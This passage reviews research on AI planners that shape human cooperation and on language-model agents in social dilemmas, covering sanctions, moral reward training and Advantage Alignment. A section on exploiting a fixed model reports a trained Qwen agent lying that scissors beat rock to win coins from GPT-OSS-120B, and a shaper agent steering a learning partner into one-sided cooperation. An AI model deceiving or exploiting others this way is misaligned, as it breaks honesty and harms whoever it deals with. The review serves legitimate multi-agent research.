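Koster and colleagues report that surplus was about 150% greater under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules. It was also more equally distributed. The equal and mixed rules had even lower Gini coefficients, but mainly because their players all ended up with little. The planner did not clearly keep more people in the game than the mixed rule did. All four players were still active at the end in about 36% of games under the planner and 30% under the mixed rule, and the average number of active players did not differ significantly.

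The planner divided offers more equally when the pool was large. When the pool was small, it concentrated offers on players who returned a lot. If a player returned nothing, the planner typically withheld offers for one to five rounds and then made a generous one. Koster and colleagues compare this to forgiving versions of tit-for-tat.

They then condensed the policy into a formula that keeps the fixed rules but sets w = (R/200)²². The effect on a player that returned nothing in the previous round is easy to calculate:

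| Pool | Weight on equal shares (w) | Offer to a player that returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

Players can return only whole units, so an offer below 1 leaves them with nothing to return. Defectors therefore receive too little to take part while the pool is low, and enough to rejoin once it is nearly full. In simulations, less steep formulas did worse because they brought players back with offers too small to be useful.

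### Telling players the rule

Players had to work out the rule from experience in the first experiment, but in the second they read a description beforehand. Players under the formula read that a "manager" would give to everyone when the pool was large and favour those who returned the most when it was small. Players under the learned planner read only that it aimed to let everybody earn as much as possible. The formula and the planner both produced a larger surplus than the proportional rule, with no significant difference between them, and the formula produced the least inequality. The rule can therefore work even when people know it.

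For a third experiment, Koster and colleagues retrained the planner on data from 990 games and tested it against the formula, with 80 groups playing under each. The new planner produced a larger surplus but more inequality. Players rated the formula as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. Each player rated only the rule they had played under, and the instructions explained the formula much more fully than the planner, so the ratings may partly reflect that difference in explanation.

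In a fourth experiment, 80 groups stayed together for three games in a row, half under the retrained planner and half under the proportional rule. The groups under the proportional rule were also told that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer. The surplus grew from the first game to the third under the planner but shrank under the proportional rule, so telling people how to sustain the pool was not enough to make them do it.

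### Changing who meets whom

A planner can influence who interacts with whom instead of allocating resources. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) designed a game for this in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*. In the game, 16 players form a network and play 15 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects. A player who cooperates loses 0.05 per neighbour and gives each of them 0.1. The planner then recommends making or breaking particular links, and the players can refuse.

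The simulated players were simpler here. They followed equations fitted to human data, in which a player's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours the player had and how many of them cooperated. McKee and colleagues tested the trained planner and three alternatives on 768 people. Cooperation started at an average of 69.5%.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
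| No changes to the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Fixed rule that clusters cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The clustering rule follows Shirado and Christakis's *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020). In their experiments with 1,024 people, hand-programmed bots that intervened in the choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. The two studies used different games, but this result suggests that a hand-written strategy can do much better than it did in McKee and colleagues' comparison.

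The learned planner almost always linked cooperators with each other and broke links between defectors. Early in the game it often linked defectors with cooperators, but later it increasingly separated the two groups. Defectors ended up with few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

The payoffs explain part of the planner's success. Defecting saves a player 0.60 if it has 12 neighbours but only 0.10 if it has two, so players with fewer neighbours have less reason to defect. But defecting always saves something, and its average payoff never fell below that of cooperating. A selfish learner that considers only the current round would defect in any of these networks. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity also influenced their players. If so, the planner relied on motives that people already had but that designers would have to build into artificial agents.

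As in the trust game, a simple rule could replace the neural network. McKee and colleagues wrote one that uses only the players' latest choices and the round number. It recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, it worked about as well as the learned planner. They also tested whether having many links was enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperation fell both under a planner that matched the learned planner's number of links but ignored players' choices and under one that made as many links as it could.

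### Half an hour online

All these experiments took place online, and most people finished in about half an hour. McKee and colleagues' participants earned an average of $11.79, and those in the voting study earned up to £8. In the trust game, each unit was worth £0.008, so a player who kept a whole offer of 50 instead of the sustainable share gained about 29 pence. It is hard to know from these experiments how people would respond if their livelihoods were at stake.

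Short experiments can also overstate effects that wear off. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested default amounts in a game where people take from a shared resource. A low default led people to take less and a high one led them to take more, but both effects were temporary, and the low default's effect faded sooner. A default is only a suggestion, whereas the planner in the trust game controls what people get. The planner's results improved over three games, but those games averaged fewer than 30 rounds each.

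The new participants had not interacted with the planner before, but they came from much the same population as the people it had trained on. Koster and colleagues recruited only in the UK and USA and collected no demographic data. Herrmann and colleagues found that punishing free-riders raised contributions in some cities but not in others, so withholding offers from defectors might not work everywhere either.

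Tacchetti and colleagues describe a more basic problem. A planner needs a model of how people behave under its rule, but the available data come from people playing under other rules. This was not much of a problem in the trust game, where the simulated players predicted the formula's results without having trained on any games that used it. *HCMD-zero* (2022) addresses the problem by starting with a random rule, collecting votes from people, retraining the planner on simulated versions of them, and repeating the process with new people. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven cycles, people preferred the resulting rule to strong rules designed by hand.

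Repetition doesn't solve every problem. Tacchetti and colleagues note that imitation can miss sudden shifts in a whole group's behaviour, and that people who know their play will train a planner may try to influence it. The fishing boat that pretended to want a smaller catch gained from this kind of influence. Players had little opportunity to do this in these experiments, because the people who provided the training data were not the ones who played under the finished planner.

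Larger systems have not yet been tested on people. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends resource planning to networks of overlapping pools, but tests this only on simulated players whose strategies evolve by a fixed rule.

### Who gets to steer?

A planner that learns how people respond to incentives gives power to whoever sets its goal. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling the voting method democratic. They argue that democracy also requires leadership, organised groups and deliberation, in which people may change their minds. An algorithm that adds up existing preferences, they say, leaves no room for this. They also warn that power could pass to the companies that have the data, computing power and expertise.

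Koster and colleagues addressed some of these concerns in their original paper. They reject "AI government" and present their method as a way to develop policies, with elected people deciding whether to implement them. They accept that a majority could use such a planner against a minority, and suggest building protections into its goal, much as laws protect minorities. In their game, head players already had some protection because they could stop contributing, but a minority with nothing to withhold would not have this leverage.

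In their later review, Tacchetti and colleagues concede that votes alone provide only a limited form of democracy, and hope that language technology will help people deliberate. They also warn that opaque algorithms that shape social networks could have harmful side effects, such as polarised opinions. They describe the research as largely proof of concept and say its practitioners do not consider the resulting policies ready for use.

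Consent is a separate issue. McKee and colleagues point out that their players could reject any recommendation, and propose that future studies let people opt out of the planner altogether. Rejecting a recommendation is a weaker right than opting out, and players in the trust game could not refuse the manager at all. Voters in the Democratic AI study could choose between two rules, but in the contest with human referees they didn't know which rule was the machine's. Koster and colleagues accept that some voters might have preferred a human if they had known.

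A planner can also be a source of ideas instead of an authority. People can read the trust-game formula, argue about it and adopt or reject it without running the neural network behind it, and Koster and colleagues hope that machine learning will inform human policymakers in this way. Their results show why people should also have a say in the planner's goal. The researchers had set the planner to maximise total surplus, but the players preferred the formula, which produced slightly less surplus and divided it more equally.

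## Do these methods work with language-model agents?

Most of the agents described so far began with random behaviour and learned everything from rewards. A language model has already learned to predict human text, and its developers have usually trained it to follow instructions. It therefore brings habits of sharing and bargaining to a game it has never played, and its training text probably included discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

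Incentives can affect a language-model agent in two ways, depending on whether it is prompted or trained. A prompted agent reads a description of the rules, the payoffs and the game so far, then writes its next move. Its parameters never change, so a fine affects it only as part of the text it reads. A trained agent receives its payoffs as rewards that update its parameters, like the agents in earlier sections. The thresholds calculated for learners, such as a fine above 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, apply only to trained agents. A prompted agent may still adapt during a game, as Weis and colleagues' small sequence models did, but those models had already been trained against varied partners, with rewards for doing well.

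### Prompted agents that can join a sanctioning group

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted an experiment in which people chose between two groups. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of the groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's project. The project multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group's members. In one group, members can then use another 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 away.

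If all seven agents join the same group, an agent loses about 15.4 tokens by contributing everything it has. The others would have to spend 16 tokens on rewards to make up for this loss, but only 6 on punishments to make free-riding unprofitable. As with people, each agent does better if another spends the tokens on punishment.

| | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Average payoff | Punishments per reward |
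|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 | 0.22 |
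| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They all contributed less than the other four models, and o1-mini put in 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its choices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may even undermine it.

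The comparison supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. OpenAI made all the reasoning models, and o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each.

Contributions also don't tell us how well a group did. Without sanctions, agents contributing as much as o3-mini did at high effort would have averaged about 47.5 tokens per round. They got 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but every token spent on punishment costs the group 4, so these agents punished away more than their cooperation had earned. (This calculation assumes that both groups receive the extra 20 tokens. The paper's description gives them only to the sanctioning group, but the reported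 payoffs make sense only if everyone gets them.)

People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the opposite. The successful models hardly punished, so their cooperation probably came much more from habits they already had than from the threat of a fine. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the models no goal in the prompt. One of o1-mini's explanations was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, while Llama also mentioned the project's earnings. The models may therefore have differed in what they took the game's aim to be, as well as in how well they reasoned about it.

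### Punishment that lowers contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026, put prompted agents through Herrmann and colleagues' game of four players and ten rounds. The models were six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family released in 2024. These are the average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens:

| Parameters | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
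|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |

Part of this contrast comes from the games without punishment, where people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round while the models' stayed level or rose slightly. Punishment therefore had less free-riding to correct among the models.

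The 1.5, 7 and 14 billion-parameter models punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest model did the reverse. Teo warns that this pattern is unstable. It changes with the wording of the prompt, and in the first round the 7 billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors. The program that processed the models' answers also recorded no punishment whenever it couldn't interpret an answer, so the models may have punished more than the results show.

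The agents may also not have known, when they contributed, that others could punish them. Teo's appendix is meant to reproduce all the prompts, and those that ask for a contribution list past contributions and earnings but don't mention punishment. If the agents saw nothing else, they could have seen a fine only as an unexplained drop in earnings. The punishment prompt shows only the current round, so an agent could not knowingly retaliate for an earlier fine either. Teo found almost no correlation between receiving punishment and later handing it out, and interprets this as a lack of retaliatory reasoning, but the information missing from the prompts is a simpler explanation.

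Another of Teo's tests suggests that the largest model can reciprocate when it has the relevant information. Teo told the model the average amount the others would contribute and asked how much it would contribute. For each extra token from the others, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. The usual range for people who cooperate conditionally is 0.5 to 0.7. Smaller models responded less. The largest model also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as a reciprocating player should. However, it generally kept contributing when told that the current round was the last.

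More capable models may behave differently in that last round. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, *Large Language Models Converge on Competitive Rationality but Diverge on Cooperation across Providers and Generations*, which ran 25 models through 38 games. Models defected in the last round of games with a known end. The most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative one, so results from one prompted model are a poor guide to another.

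### Norms that agents write and vote on

Models are told the payoffs in both of these games, so they might recognise the game and repeat a familiar answer. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) removed the payoff table in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents share a renewable resource and have to infer the effects of harvesting and punishing from experience. The resource grows fastest when it is at half its capacity. For example, with a capacity of 100 units and a growth rate of 0.4, a stock of 50 grows by 10 units, but a stock of 90 grows by only 3.6.

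In each round, agents choose how hard to harvest, read what a few others did and how they fared, and may give up some of their own payoff to punish one of them. Each agent then proposes a rule in ordinary language. The group votes, and the winning rule appears in everyone's next prompt. The agents themselves judge whether anyone has broken it. They learn from one another entirely through the prompt.

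Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation with different language models, but that the models differ systematically in how well they sustain it and in the norms they form. They first checked the game's design against known findings about people, including that cooperation declines when punishment is no longer possible, using simple programmed agents that copied higher earners' strategies by a formula. The language-model agents copy nothing automatically, so the checks are better evidence for the design than for any claim that these agents respond to punishment as people do.

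### Training with moral rewards

Further training can build a social reward into a language model much as Hughes and colleagues built inequity aversion into smaller networks. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They used two kinds of intrinsic reward:

- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
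- The deontological reward, named after the view that some acts are wrong in themselves, is a penalty for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round.

The utilitarian reward leaves an agent open to exploitation, like any reward for the group total. With the payoffs used earlier, a deontological penalty above 1 makes cooperating better than defecting only after the partner has cooperated. Adding this penalty to the game payoffs leads to something close to tit-for-tat, and designers only have to specify which act is wrong.

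Tennant and colleagues found that moral training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with small payoff tables. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that this doesn't establish that the model generalises, because the training and test games are too similar and the training is too long. A model trained to choose between two labels may do well on another two-choice game without having learned anything that would help it negotiate.

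Later work varies the training signal. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the choices that a self-interested or a moral player would make, then trains GPT-4o to copy them. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses a second language model to score the agent's moral reasoning, in experiments with models of up to 27 billion parameters.

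### Selfish training removes cooperative habits

Language models that start out cooperating can still learn to defect, as smaller learners do. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own payoffs in three two-player games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt called the actions A and B to hide which game it was. Every model at first earned more than mutual defection yields, then drifted towards mutual defection.

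The other two games involve dividing items that the players value differently. In one, Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The pair does best when both are honest about their hands and the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, which averages 50 points per player. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five, for an average of 27.5. Selfishly trained models told each other their hands truthfully and then both asked for all ten coins.

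To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method for smaller networks from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An advantage is the difference between the return after an action and the return expected beforehand. The method credits the agent's action at step t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where the sum covers all earlier steps k. A₁ is the agent's own advantage, A₂ is its partner's, β sets the strength of the added term and γ discounts older steps. The first term is ordinary selfish learning. The second multiplies the partner's current gain by how well things have recently gone for the agent.

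Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and the agent's only earlier advantage was −2, in the previous round, when its partner defected. The discounted sum of earlier advantages is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, so an action that benefits the partner by 2 gets an extra credit of 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × (−1.8) = −1.62. An action that harms the partner by 2 gets +1.62. If the earlier advantage had been positive, the signs would be reversed. The Reciprocator's intrinsic reward works similarly. Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages only during training. Afterwards, the agent sees only its own side of the game.

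Piche and colleagues ran the method eight times on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Group total and group total | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Group total and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
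| Advantage Alignment and group total | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the group's total reward were easy to exploit, like Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents in Coins. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated somewhat less but were harder to exploit. Two of the eight runs ended in permanent defection, which implies that the other six averaged about 46.

An agent trained with Advantage Alignment scores 1.3 points lower than a selfishly trained agent when its partner is selfish, but 11.6 points higher when its partner also uses Advantage Alignment. If those are the only two kinds of partner, Advantage Alignment gives the agent's owner a higher average score when more than about one partner in ten uses it.

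In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with the method averaged 2.96 per round in a three-run comparison, close to the 3 that mutual cooperation yields. Without the added term, they averaged 1, the payoff for mutual defection. In the third game, where the players know each other's values and cannot talk, Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 with each other, or 86% of the maximum, while two defectors earned 82.5. In this game, the method also depended on agents playing half their games against earlier versions of themselves. When Piche and colleagues removed the earlier versions, returns fell to the level of defection.

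Prompting was a poor substitute for this training. When the researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the two games about dividing items.

### Exploiting a fixed model

A prompted agent does not learn from being exploited, so another agent can train against it until a weakness turns up. Piche and colleagues trained a 7 billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025 set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. The smaller model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which would mean it valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-5 nano, also set to low effort, accepted similar claims in a single run.

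When a new selfish learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, because its partner's reciprocity made cooperation the best response. Eccles and colleagues wanted their imitator agents to have this effect, and here it occurred in a game with private information and free conversation.

It is less clear how far the method extends beyond these cases. The same settings failed on Olmo3 7B Instruct, a model of similar size, whose output became malformed after roughly 400 training steps in all three runs. Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so their results do not show whether an agent that learned to reciprocate in one game would do so in another. They also tested only two-player games.

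### Steering a partner that keeps learning

An agent can also exploit a partner that does learn. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted model-free opponent shaping to Gemma-2-2b-it in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. A "shaper" plays five consecutive 20-round episodes with a selfish learner that updates its parameters after each episode. The shaper's prompt includes a count of all previous outcomes, and the shaper updates its own parameters only after the fifth episode, to maximise its total reward. The experiment therefore combines the two channels, because the shaper tracks its partner through the prompt and learns through training how to influence it.

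In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners each earned 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection. A shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10, so the partner almost always cooperated while the shaper almost always defected. The shaper had cooperated at first and then gradually stopped. The partner could have earned more by defecting, but perhaps it had stopped trying it, as Yang and colleagues suggest for recipients in Escape Room.

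The same method led to mutual cooperation in every run when the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation above all its other payoffs, which amounts to an intrinsic social reward. They left its partner's payoffs unchanged, and the partner earned 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs was less suitable, because the equilibrium was then for the shaper to cooperate and its partner to defect. In Stag Hunt, the payoffs needed no change, and both players' average rose from 1.30 to 3.96.

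These agents choose between two single-word actions and cannot talk to each other, so they have far fewer ways to influence each other than language models usually do. Garcia Segura and colleagues expect that conversation could change the results substantially.

### Learning what to pay

None of the language models in the studies cited here learns an incentive function the way LIO agents do. Piche and colleagues mention LIO only as related work. The agents in the sanctioning experiment can pay each other, but they choose the amounts from the prompt alone and are not trained to learn which payments change a partner's behaviour.

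LIO would be hard to apply directly, because it relies on calculating the recipient's next update, and a language model has billions of parameters to update. Piche and colleagues rejected LOLA for a similar reason, since the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. If the recipient is prompted rather than trained, there is no update to calculate. The giver would have to learn by trial and error which offers change the recipient's next answer, and the wording of an offer might matter as much as its size.

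A design based on Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper seems more practical, because the shaper learns from its partner's behaviour over several updates without access to the partner's parameters. Letting it pay its partner as an extra action would test whether a language model can discover a useful incentive. Given how the shaper treated its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the test should also measure the recipient's final payoff.
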